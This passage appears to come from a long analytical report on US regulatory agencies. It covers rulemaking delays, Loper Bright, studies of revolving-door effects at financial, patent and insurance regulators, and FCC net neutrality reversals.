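Emergency orders skip almost all the usual rulemaking steps, but they usually last for a limited time and require proof of serious danger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in all. Regulators in China and Europe had already grounded it. The FAA had the legal power to act first, so something else caused its delay. Courts can also find that an agency has exceeded its emergency powers. OSHA issued an emergency standard in November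 2021 requiring large employers to have workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022.

The last shortcut is to adopt a standard that somebody else has written. An agency that incorporates a private electrical code by reference makes it binding without having to draft it, though it normally still has to take comments on the adoption. This may save years on a first rule, but it does little to speed up revisions because federal rules tie the agency to the edition it adopted. If the private body improves its standard the next year, the old edition stays law until the agency acts again. Engineers from the regulated companies also often sit on the committees that write such standards.

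### How companies use the procedure

The steps that protect the public from careless rules also give companies chances to intervene. Wendy Wagner's account of information overload explains how this can slow rulemaking. An agency that ignores a serious technical objection risks losing in court, so when a company files hundreds of pages of objections, officials have to work through them. Her account doesn't assume bad faith, because a lawyer who leaves out an argument may be unable to raise it later. Public-interest groups with small budgets can't keep up with the growing record, and some drop out. The agency then hears mainly from the industry, and officials have a reason to settle disputes with it before the public sees a draft.

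Jason and Susan Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared the draft and final versions of more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with nearly 1,700 comments. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but didn't appear to do so for other groups. Most of these rules attracted little public attention, so the result may not hold for rules that attract more. It also doesn't establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, since businesses may have submitted better information about costs. Love later found that most agency citations to comments came with no change in the binding text, which suggests that influence through comments is limited. It is harder to trace what companies told agencies before the drafts appeared.

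White House review gives industry another chance to influence rules. In 2011, Congress ordered the FDA to propose new food safety rules within a year. *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014) reports that the White House office that reviews rules had at most 120 days but kept the drafts for a year, meeting industry and public-interest groups in the meantime. The office removed certain testing and monitoring requirements before releasing the drafts, and the FDA published its proposals exactly a year late. This is consistent with industry influence, but also with a White House that thought the requirements cost too much, and public-interest groups had meetings too.

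White House review led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules in GAO's 2009 sample, including changes to the text of the rule itself in five of them. One change to an FDA rule on dietary supplements cut the time that companies had to keep reserve samples from three years to two. GAO found that agencies didn't consistently record who had asked for a change, which makes capture during this review hard to prove or rule out.

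### After Loper Bright

For forty years, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and courts then check that the agency stays within the limits of that discretion.

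The decision should slow agencies down in two ways. First, they have to defend their reading of a statute as the best one, not just a reasonable one, which takes more legal work before a draft appears. Second, an agency could previously switch from one reasonable reading to another as circumstances changed, but now it needs a new statute to depart from the reading a court has settled on as best. This second effect probably matters more in technical fields, where an agency applying an old statute to a new technology may have to wait for gridlocked legislators to act.

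There is little evidence of how much the decision has slowed rulemaking. Many rules that agencies began after June 2024 won't have reached an appeals court yet, and the change of president in January 2025 altered the pace of regulation for other reasons.

*Loper Bright* has encouraged faster repeals. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to identify rules that were unlawful under *Loper Bright* and nine other Supreme Court decisions, and to repeal them without notice and comment where the law's good-cause exception allowed it. A repeal that skips those steps may fail in court. But the order illustrates that a decision restricting agencies doesn't slow all of them equally, because an agency that wants fewer rules can cite the decision as a reason to repeal them quickly.

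### Staff, powers or political will

The Interior Department's record provides some evidence of what makes an agency fast, although it shows more about how many rules were proposed than how long each one took. The Bureau of Mines usually proposed three or four rules a year in the 1960s. In 1968 an explosion in a West Virginia coal mine killed 78 people, and the next year Congress gave the department a broad mandate to write mine safety standards. The bureau proposed 11 rules in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 12 in 1972. The Fish and Wildlife Service went from roughly 15 to 20 proposals a year in the 1960s to more than 50 in the 1980s, mostly because of the Endangered Species Act.

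Funding may also affect how many rules an agency issues. Spending and rule output both fell at the National Park Service and the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and both rose at the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Land Management. Yackee and Yackee offer these explanations tentatively. Congress tends to give money and new duties to the same agencies, so it's hard to separate the effect of more staff from that of more duties.

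An agency's legal powers seem to limit how fast it can make rules. OSHA has specialists but still takes a decade, while BIS can bind exporters in days because its statute exempts it from most of the usual procedure. How fast an agency moves within that limit depends on political will. BIS left the gap in the chip controls open for years, even though it already had the legal powers it later used to close it. *A Race for the Regs* argues that a party controlling both Congress and the White House has a particular reason to demand quick rules, because the next election could change who writes them.

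Expert staff matter more for the quality of a quick rule than for its speed. They can spot a term that needs a definition or a loophole that companies will quickly find, and they can build the record a court will want. On this evidence, the second claim in the opening section, that speed needs experts, holds mainly in a weaker form, that an agency without experts works at the same pace but makes more mistakes. Even that is more plausible than proven, because the timing studies did not measure how well the rules worked.

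## Do financial regulators go easy on future employers?

Banks, insurers and law firms want to hire the same financial experts that regulators employ, usually at higher pay. The last of the four claims in the opening section was that such ties bias officials' decisions. Economists have tested this claim repeatedly on financial regulators and found conflicting results, partly because they had data on different kinds of decisions.

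### Two theories with opposite predictions

According to the "quid pro quo" theory, officials treat companies leniently because they hope to get a job at one later. They can do this by sensing what a future employer would appreciate, without an explicit deal.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) introduces the "regulatory schooling" theory, in which officials learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge to the industry, so they gain when regulation is strict or complex. A closely related argument is that government lawyers who win hard cases show their skill to private firms.

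If the quid pro quo explanation is right, officials who later join the industry should be more lenient than colleagues who stay, and fewer should leave while their agency is strict. If the schooling explanation is right, those who leave should be at least as strict as those who stay, and heavy enforcement should increase movement in both directions, as newcomers arrive to learn the rules and experienced staff leave to profit from knowing them.

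The public can lose either way, because schooling gives officials a reason to make rules needlessly complicated. That wouldn't be capture in the usual sense, since most companies don't want complicated rules.

The same official can face both incentives. Suppose a lenient official has a 50 per cent chance of a job that pays $100,000 more, an expected gain of $50,000. Being strict makes the official's expertise more valuable, which increases the raise to $140,000, but it also puts off some employers. If strictness lowers the chance of a job to 40 per cent, the expected gain is $56,000 and the official is better off being strict, but at 30 per cent it is only $42,000 and leniency is the better choice. A study that compares average strictness measures only the net effect of the two incentives.

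### When bank regulators leave

Lucca and his co-authors used the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for a US bank regulator to trace their careers from 1988 to 2013. They compared job moves with the number of severe enforcement orders, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice, that each federal regulator issued in each state and year.

When enforcement was heavier, more people joined regulators from the private sector, and more left regulators for private-sector jobs. The effect on arrivals was about six times as large as the effect on departures. The quid pro quo hypothesis predicts fewer departures at such times, so the pattern fits the schooling hypothesis better.

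It is weak evidence about individual behaviour, though. Regulators hire when banks are in trouble, and a bank under an enforcement order needs people who know how to satisfy the regulator. Both could produce the pattern even if nobody joined an agency to be schooled. The data also don't connect officials with their decisions. If a lenient examiner left for a grateful bank during a strict year, the departure would count against quid pro quo. Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve". (Lucca worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the regulators in the sample.)

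The CVs are better evidence of how hard it is to keep staff. About 88 per cent of people who started at a regulator in 1988 stayed for three years or more, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, but people with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate left about two years earlier than others. Restricting moves to the private sector without improving pay or careers could therefore drive away the people agencies most need. But overall movement between regulators and the private sector was less than half as frequent as job changes within the private sector.

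### Lawyers at the SEC

A better test would link each official to their cases. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014; journal version 2015) did this for 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. By the end of data collection, 31 per cent had left for private law firms, 11 per cent for other employers, and the rest were still at the SEC.

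The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors brought parallel criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They didn't use settlements, because 93 per cent of cases settled and a settlement can reflect a weak or a strong case.

SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages in cases where damages were awarded, but their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The differences were clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with cases handled by lawyers who joined a firm with a middling level of this specialisation, those handled by lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had 28 per cent higher damages, and were 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per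 cent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. If lawyers mainly traded leniency for future jobs, those who joined the specialised firms should have been the most lenient.

The best lawyers may win more and get better offers, which could explain the pattern. The researchers controlled for education and experience, and the results also held after they modelled each lawyer's likelihood of leaving. However, they found some signs of favours. On certain measures, enforcement was weaker when future specialists worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or later joined firms with many SEC alumni.

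The employers in this study were defence law firms rather than companies the SEC regulates. These firms earn money when the SEC is aggressive, and they want lawyers who can argue a case. A bank hiring its former supervisor may want something else, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to bank examiners.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The clearest test of whether regulators favour particular future employers comes from outside finance. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied more than a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners decide whether to grant a patent and how much it covers. Many later join the law firms that file applications, and they can see which firm filed each one.

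Unlike the SEC researchers, Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different firms, so an examiner who was generous to everybody didn't distort the result. The office also assigns applications roughly at random within specialised units, which makes it hard for examiners to pick easy cases. Supervisors must review the work of junior examiners, but in practice they mostly approve it.

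Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. This alone doesn't prove that the examiners were trying to get hired. An examiner might have had good reasons to like a firm's work and joined the firm for the same reasons, or a firm might have hired an examiner because the examiner had been generous to it.

Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that a patent examiner might have hoped to join but didn't. People often choose jobs by location, and examiners granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other firms in the same postal code as their eventual employer. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

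The patents that examiners granted to their future employers were probably worse, too. They received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a common though imperfect measure of quality.

This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job can bias decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann don't conclude that the government should restrict later employment. The same prospect may also attract better examiners or make them work harder, benefits their method can't measure. A plausible reason the result differs from the SEC's is that a trial lawyer shows skill by winning in public, whereas an examiner can please a firm with an approval that few outsiders will check.

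### State insurance commissioners

In each US state, an insurance commissioner oversees whether insurers have enough money to pay claims. The commissioners' decisions attract little attention but involve large sums. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) traced 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018 and found that 37 per cent went on to work in the industry. InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides* reports a higher share for one group, with 24 of the 50 commissioners in office a decade earlier going directly into insurance.

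Commissioners must normally examine each insurer at least once every five years, but can do so earlier if a company looks weak. Insurers pay for these examinations, which last eight months on average, and may have to correct their published accounts afterwards. A commissioner can therefore favour an insurer by not examining it early.

Insurance commissioners who later joined the industry carried out 9 per cent fewer examinations a year than other commissioners and were 13.6 per cent less likely to order an early one. Their examinations were also 7 per cent less likely to force an insurer to correct its accounts, and the difference was larger for big insurers, which were the most likely future employers. Tenekedjieva found no sign that these commissioners made up for this with other penalties.

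In the year before leaving, these commissioners examined insurers more often, but the results were still milder. Tenekedjieva suggests that the commissioners were introducing themselves to potential employers, and that insurers wanted to finish an examination before a tougher successor arrived. Counting only the examinations in that year would therefore make these commissioners look strict.

Lenient commissioners may simply be more willing to work for insurers. Tenekedjieva tested this explanation using 14 changes in 12 states' laws on commissioners' later employment, including cooling-off periods. When states tightened these laws, commissioners who later joined the industry became stricter. A law can't easily change a serving commissioner's character, so this suggests that the prospect of a job had made them more lenient. But the sample is small, and states may have tightened their laws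 for reasons that also made commissioners stricter.

The harm to the public is harder to estimate. During the 2008 financial crisis, insurers in states with such commissioners overstated their capital by up to 10 per cent. Tenekedjieva also calculates that customers may overpay by up to $27 billion a year. This estimate combines the observation that insurers sell less after correcting their accounts with a guess at how many corrections lenient commissioners failed to require. The figure is better treated as a rough upper limit than as a measured loss.

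*Regulator Performance, Regulatory Environment and Outcomes* (Grace and Phillips, 2008) found that car insurance cost slightly more under commissioners who later joined the industry. Under commissioners who moved to another state government job, prices in regulated states didn't differ from those in a competitive market.

### What employers buy, and what agency heads do

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at financial firms from 2001 to 2015 who had worked for the SEC, the Federal Reserve or other regulators. When a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by 0.6 per cent on average, relative to its industry.

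The price rise fits both theories, because investors could have expected either favours or better management. But in the following quarter, the part of a firm's share-price volatility that market movements don't explain fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average, and the firm borrowed less. Shive and Forster also found little sign of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years before and after the hire. They think firms often hire former regulators to help them reduce risk, perhaps because the regulator has demanded it. This explains why a firm wants a former official, but it doesn't show how that official behaved while in government.

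Other evidence suggests that regulators do go easy on future employers. Tenekedjieva cites work by Emery and Faccio in which companies that hired federal regulators paid fewer fines but committed more violations. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, cite a study in which companies got faster approvals, possibly as a favour, before appointing former officials of the US Department of Agriculture.

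Duchin and Wang's data cover roughly 500 heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69 per cent had worked in the private sector before, and 64 per cent went there afterwards. Agencies under heads who had moved between the sectors took 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year than those under other heads, and their rules were more likely to be unusually complex. Both results fit the schooling hypothesis, which holds that tougher and more complex regulation makes officials' expertise more valuable to future employers. But the heads' careers may not explain the results, because presidents choose agency heads and a head may inherit cases that a predecessor began. The comparison also counts people with earlier private-sector jobs, so it can't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of hoping for a future job.

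Research on federal salaries offers more direct evidence of officials' interest in future jobs. Certain restrictions on later employment apply only to officials paid above a threshold, so an official who wants to keep their options open has a reason to stay just below it. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) reports that federal salaries bunch just below the threshold. The SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2013, and bunching appeared there only from 2014. Agencies with more bunching also imposed lighter burdens on companies.

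*A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) cites an estimate that, at agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries, 49 per cent of regulators respond to career incentives. They give up 7.4 per cent of their potential pay to protect their prospects. The paper's own model treats a future job as a financial option, because the official shares in a company's success if it prospers but can look elsewhere if it fails. Such an official might tolerate more risk than the public would want.

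The salary evidence convincingly shows that many officials care about industry jobs, but it is less conclusive about capture, because a cheaper rule may also be a better one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the effects differ between agencies, which seems the fairest reading of the studies so far.

### One bank, two supervisors

All these studies concern the careers of individuals, but *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) compares whole agencies. State-chartered US banks have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two have generally taken turns examining the smaller, healthier banks every 12 or 18 months.

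A simple comparison of state and federal ratings would be misleading because banks choose their charter, which gives them some choice of regulator, and a weak bank might look for a lenient one. The rotation between state and federal supervisors largely solves this problem, since the schedule determines who examines a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition.

Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), considering its capital, the quality of its loans, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market movements. The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may open branches or merge. The researchers estimated

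rating = bank effect + quarter effect + βF + error

where F is 1 if a federal agency leads the examination and 0 if a state agency does. The bank effect removes lasting differences between banks, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect all banks at once. What remains, β, is the average difference between federal and state ratings of the same bank.

Across 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010, β was 0.095. That is as if federal examiners gave about one bank in ten a rating one notch worse than state examiners would have. It may sound small, but ratings rarely change, and the difference equals about a third of a bank's usual variation. When ratings did change, the two kinds of supervisor tended to move them in opposite directions:

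| Banks | Downgrades from federal / state examiners | Upgrades from federal / state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised with the Federal Reserve | 73% / 27% | 35% / 65% |
| Supervised with the FDIC | 60% / 40% | 46% / 54% |
| All | 62% / 38% | 45% / 55% |

Under federal supervision, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, while their lending grew at the same rate. If banks put their accounts in better order before a federal inspection, the real difference in strictness was larger than the difference in ratings.

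States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, although a stricter supervisor isn't automatically a better one. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was 40 per cent more likely to become a "problem bank", one rated 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that lenient supervisors delayed necessary action, though they admit that it doesn't prove cause. In the published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*, they conclude only that inconsistency "may adversely impact" regulation.

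They then tested whether the leniency came from concern for the local economy, a lack of resources, or corruption, in which they include the revolving door. The local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50 per cent wider. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. Measures of state corruption didn't explain the gap.

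States whose examiners moved into finance more often had stricter supervision, not the more lenient supervision that a quid pro quo would predict. The researchers suggest that banks hire capable examiners, and that these examiners are stricter. But they use the same measure to indicate skill and to test for the revolving door, so it can't separate the two very well. A statewide average could also hide an examiner who favoured one bank.

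The study's main lesson is that institutional design affects supervision. State and federal examiners applied the same rules to the same banks, and both could leave for industry jobs, but their agencies differed in whom they answered to and what resources they had. A state keeps jobs and loans when a struggling local bank stays open, while the federal insurance fund bears much of the cost if the bank later fails. Even an honest state supervisor might therefore wait too long to act, and restrictions on later employment wouldn't remove that incentive.

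By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this would count as capture only if the banks had caused it. It may instead reflect sensitivity to local politics, which can also undermine a regulator's independence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest deciding in advance when a more distant regulator can step in, especially in bad times and at larger banks.

Congress wanted the rotation to spare banks from facing both supervisors in the same year, but this lighter procedure seems to have come with weaker supervision. Once the rotation began, state banks had lower costs and better ratings than similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed, but they also held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans.

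### When regulators think like the industry

Kwak's theory of cultural capture applies even to regulators who don't want a job in the industry. A supervisor who plans to stay in government for life can come to believe that a bank's risk models are sound because everyone they respect believes it.

Most of the studies above compare officials who leave with officials who stay. If the whole agency shares the industry's outlook, the two groups will behave alike, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the industry had no influence.

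According to ProMarket, SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers, many of whom are hostile to class actions by investors, but rarely meet the lawyers who bring those actions. The SEC lawyers may absorb that hostility and use their discretion in ways that undermine investors' lawsuits. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, find the research on ordinary SEC staff inconclusive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, they are concerned instead that capture could happen through the heads of the SEC's divisions, who may bring cultural biases with them.

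The best-known account from inside a bank regulator is a 2009 report by David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University. William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked him to examine what had gone wrong in its supervision before the financial crisis. Beim found that staff were reluctant to speak up or contradict their superiors, and that supervisors deferred too much to banks. He also found that seeking internal consensus could weaken examiners' findings.

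Beim's report supports Kwak's idea, but it also describes ordinary bureaucratic caution, which could have kept examiners quiet even if they had no sympathy for banks. The report relied on interviews conducted after a disaster and had no comparison group. Still, interviews can reveal objections that people kept to themselves in meetings, which don't appear in enforcement databases.

A background in the industry doesn't always have a visible effect. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, report that 40 per cent of executives on the boards of national bank supervisors had worked in finance. Appointing them generally made no difference to banks' market value, capital or growth. The exception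 was a brief rise in value for banks whose own former employees joined the board directly responsible for them, perhaps because investors expected favours. The appointments may have had no general effect because boards without finance veterans already thought much as the industry did.

### Cases that never begin

The SEC study covers only civil cases the agency filed. It leaves out people the SEC investigated but didn't charge, because the agency doesn't release that data, and administrative cases, because the researchers couldn't identify which lawyers worked on them. An SEC lawyer seeking a job might do a future employer the most valuable favour by closing an investigation, which wouldn't appear in the study's data.

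deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this indirectly. They reasoned that lawyers have less freedom to drop a case that the media are watching, so a lenient lawyer might show it in the charges instead. They found no such difference. But Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement director who joined a large law firm, cited academic research to argue that the revolving door doesn't weaken enforcement. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* objects that such research may miss subtler effects.

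Bank data have a similar gap because regulators typically deal with problems at healthy banks through informal agreements that they don't publish. Lucca's enforcement measure covers only severe public orders. Shive and Forster also had no data on informal actions, so they conclude only that any favours weren't flagrant. Patent and insurance records are more revealing because they let researchers see refusals to act as well as actions. Both studies that used those records found leniency, although the rotation study, which also covered routine examinations, found no sign that the revolving door caused it.

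Cases that are never filed can make a lenient official look strict. Suppose a lawyer has ten investigations. Five involve clients of a possible future employer and would bring in $2 million each, while the other five would bring in $10 million each. If the lawyer files all ten, the average case brings in $6 million. If the lawyer quietly drops the first five, the average rises to $10 million, and the lawyer looks unusually aggressive in the data.

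There is some evidence that the prospect of later jobs affects enforcement at the SEC. Duchin and Wang cite a 2022 study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, in which SEC lawyers filed more enforcement actions once they faced stricter limits on later jobs. That suggests lawyers had left some cases unfiled under the earlier limits. To learn which ones, researchers would need the SEC's records of closed investigations, with the names of the lawyers who closed them.

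## What do telecom regulators show about expertise, industry ties and reversals?

Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the main US telecom regulator, in 1934 to regulate communication by wire and radio. The FCC awards broadcasting licences, decides who may use which radio frequencies, and sets the terms on which telephone companies connect to each other. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They vote on the most important decisions, and those votes are on the record, whereas SEC lawyers can close an investigation without leaving a public trace.

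Many of these decisions depend on facts that the companies know best. In the 1990s, for example, the FCC had to decide which parts of a telephone network the owner must rent out to rivals. de Figueiredo and Tiller (2000) point out in *The Structure and Conduct of Corporate Lobbying* that such a rule affects a company with modern switches, a rural company with old equipment and a newcomer differently. Each may also define a separate part differently. FCC engineers have to talk to all of them to write a workable rule, so the agency gains much of its expertise through contact with the industry.

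### How commissioners voted

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2021) summarises two early studies that compared commissioners' decisions with their careers. Gormley (1979) found that decisions favourable to broadcasters were more likely when people moved from broadcasting to the FCC. Cohen (1986) found that an industry background didn't affect how commissioners voted, and that those whom the industry later hired had supported it less than their colleagues had.

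Cohen's result resembles the later finding that SEC lawyers who joined law firms had won larger damages, and it counts against the idea that commissioners simply trade votes for jobs. But the FCC had only seven seats until 1983, so a few unusual careers could have produced the pattern. Votes are also an incomplete measure of favoritism, because most FCC orders are unanimous and a commissioner can help a company by softening a draft before the vote or keeping it off the agenda.

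Emery and Faccio's study covers 258 federal agencies and the careers of 1.9 million people in senior company jobs between 2002 and 2018. A company tended to hire an agency's former officials when that agency was fining it unusually often, which is also evidence against officials doing favours for future employers. But before companies hired officials who had left just after a presidential election, they received unusually few fines and unusually many government contracts. Political appointees who expect to lose their posts have more reason to please a future employer, although Emery and Faccio call the evidence of favours circumstantial.

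Most other evidence about the FCC's revolving door consists of counts and individual cases. The Center for Public Integrity's *From government service to private practice* identified at least 199 current or former FCC officials and congressional staff who had worked as registered lobbyists. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, reviewed seven former commissioners from both parties and found that they had taken board seats and corporate advisory jobs.

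The best-known case is FCC commissioner Meredith Baker, who voted in January 2011 to approve Comcast's purchase of NBC Universal and announced that May that she was leaving to work for the combined company. The New Republic's *The FCC's Revolving Door Is Shameless* (2011) complained that although Baker couldn't lobby the FCC for two years, she could lobby the congressional committees that oversee it. The same article gives the counterexample of Kenneth Cox, who voted for the young telephone company MCI as a commissioner and went to work for it in 1971. His knowledge of government helped MCI supply evidence for the lawsuit that broke up AT&T's monopoly.

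This evidence is much thinner than the evidence for finance. It includes nothing comparable to the studies of patent examiners and insurance commissioners.

### What companies tell the agency in private

Researchers know more about how companies lobby the FCC because companies must report their private contacts with commissioners, a requirement that grew out of an old scandal. Between 1957 and 1960, a congressional subcommittee investigated whether applicants for television licences had privately approached commissioners, some of whom were suspected of accepting favours. According to *Regulating the Regulators*, two commissioners and a White House aide lost their jobs because of the inquiry, which also led to new rules on private contacts.

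de Figueiredo and Tiller collected all 930 contacts reported in January and February 1998 and analysed those on 101 issues. Large companies, alone or through trade associations, made about 69 per cent of the contacts on an average issue. The researchers also asked FCC officials and an industry lawyer to rate each issue from 1 to 5 on questions such as how much secret information a company would have to share with a trade association.

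Large companies tended to lobby the FCC through trade associations when they had similar interests, but separately when joint lobbying would have exposed their secrets to competitors. Each extra point on the secrecy scale made it 24 percentage points more likely that no trade association of large companies lobbied on the issue. Small companies lobbied less when they would have had to reveal secrets.

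This suggests that some of the most valuable information reaches the FCC from one company at a time, and that rivals who could correct it may never see the details. But de Figueiredo and Tiller measured lobbying, not its results, so their data can't show whether the FCC gave these companies what they wanted. *When Do Firms Hire Lobbyists?* (de Figueiredo and Kim, 2004) examines 150 contacts about payphone compensation, but it too explains how companies organise their lobbying, not what the lobbying achieves.

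The FCC also regulates industries that want different things. Sindik (2012), in *Two Dominant Industries, One Regulatory Agency*, describes broadcasters and wireless companies competing for its favour, which doesn't fit the usual account of an agency captured by a single industry. Rivals have good reason to point out each other's errors, but less reason to object to something that helps them both at consumers' expense.

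Industries can also turn to elected politicians to stop an agency. In the foreword to Krasnow (1973), *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation*, a former FCC chairman recalls persuading a majority of commissioners to enforce the broadcasters' own voluntary limits on advertising time. After he left, the industry put heavy pressure on his successor, and the House of Representatives quickly made its opposition clear. Pressure through elected politicians stopped commissioners who had been willing to act against the industry, as Stigler's theory would predict.

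### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites, for example because a rival service has paid for better treatment. The FCC's power to make such rules depends on two definitions that Congress wrote in 1996, and broadband arguably fits both. A "telecommunications service" transmits information without changing it, and its provider is a common carrier, which must charge reasonable prices and treat customers equally. An "information service" lets users do things such as store, process or retrieve information, and the law regulates it lightly.

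The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the appeals court decision that ended the dispute, sets out most of the history:

| FCC action | Outcome in court |
|---|---|
| 2002: calls cable internet an information service | Supreme Court upholds it in 2005 |
| 2008: acts against Comcast for secretly slowing file-sharing | D.C. Circuit overturns it in 2010 |
| 2010: adopts net neutrality rules without reclassifying broadband | D.C. Circuit rejects the approach in 2014 |
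| 2015: reclassifies broadband as a telecommunications service and adopts new rules | D.C. Circuit upholds it in 2016 |
| 2018: returns broadband to an information service and ends the rules | D.C. Circuit upholds it in 2019 |
| April 2024: reclassifies broadband again and restores the rules | Sixth Circuit suspends it on 1 August 2024 and strikes it down on 2 January 2025 |

The FCC reversed itself three times in nine years on whether common-carrier rules cover broadband, while Congress left the statutory definitions unchanged. By the usual measure, the agency was much faster than Congress. But a Sixth Circuit judge noted that the stricter common-carrier rules had applied to broadband for only three of the previous 28 years.

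Capture explains these reversals poorly. Broadband companies challenged both the 2015 and 2024 orders in court, and a captured agency would be unlikely to adopt rules that the companies opposed. The 2018 repeal gave them what they wanted, but it also restored a position the FCC had held under Presidents Clinton and Bush. The industry was also divided, since streaming services and websites stood to gain from a ban on blocking. Broadband companies may still have influenced the details. In the 2024 order, the FCC chose not to apply most of the common-carrier requirements, including price regulation, though it said they were unnecessary.

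Party control explains the timing much better. The FCC adopted the 2015 order under Obama, repealed it under Trump and restored it under Biden. Biden took office in January 2021, but Democrats had no majority on the commission until the Senate confirmed a third Democrat in September 2023. The FCC proposed the new rules within weeks. It had engineers and lawyers on staff throughout, so a lack of expertise can't explain the wait.

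Party didn't always decide FCC policy. The agency treated internet access as an information service under both Clinton and Bush. Party doesn't decide most of the FCC's work either. According to NewsLab's summary of a study of commissioners' speeches and statements from 1994 to 2017, party had only a partial effect on which topics they discussed. Net neutrality became unusually partisan, and the FCC's reversals followed.

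The unclear statute made the reversals possible. In 2005 the Supreme Court found the word "offering" in the definition ambiguous. Courts then deferred to agencies on ambiguous statutes, so the D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 order and its repeal. After *Loper Bright*, the Sixth Circuit had to decide the best reading itself.

The court held that broadband companies offer an information service because they let customers retrieve material stored elsewhere, such as a Netflix film. The FCC objected that by this logic a telephone call would also be an information service, since a caller can retrieve facts from a friend. The judges answered that a telephone company only transmits what the speakers create, whereas an internet user interacts with data stored on a computer. This reading is plausible, but a statute that needs so much interpretation gave each new FCC majority plenty of room to interpret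 it differently.

The best explanation is therefore that changes in party control supplied the motive and the unclear statute supplied the opportunity. The drift example from earlier shows why such reversals can be costly. Suppose an agency aims at a point *d* above the ideal under one party and *d* below it under the other. Its average bias is zero, but its average squared error is

d² + vA/2

which is the same as if it had always leaned towards one side by *d*. Companies and customers also have to adapt to each change, a cost that the formula leaves out. Frequent revision helps the public only if the revisions follow changes in the technology more than changes in government.

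The Sixth Circuit's ruling brought stability by taking the decision away from the FCC. The agency now has no general role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). EPIC, a privacy group that supported the rules, argues in *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) that customers also lost protection against the sale of their location data. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes that state net neutrality laws remain in effect.

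### When the government owns the phone company

State ownership posed a different threat to the independence of European telecom regulators. European Union countries opened their telephone markets to competition in the late 1990s, but many governments kept large stakes in the former monopolies. In 2000 the state still owned more than half of the main operator in France, Germany, Austria, Belgium, Greece and several other countries.

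A new telephone company can't attract many customers unless they can call people on the old network, so it pays the old operator, the incumbent, an interconnection price for carrying those calls. The incumbent wants a high price because it brings in money and makes it harder for newcomers to compete. A government that owns 60 per cent of the incumbent has a claim to €60 million of every extra €100 million in profit, so it may want a high price too.

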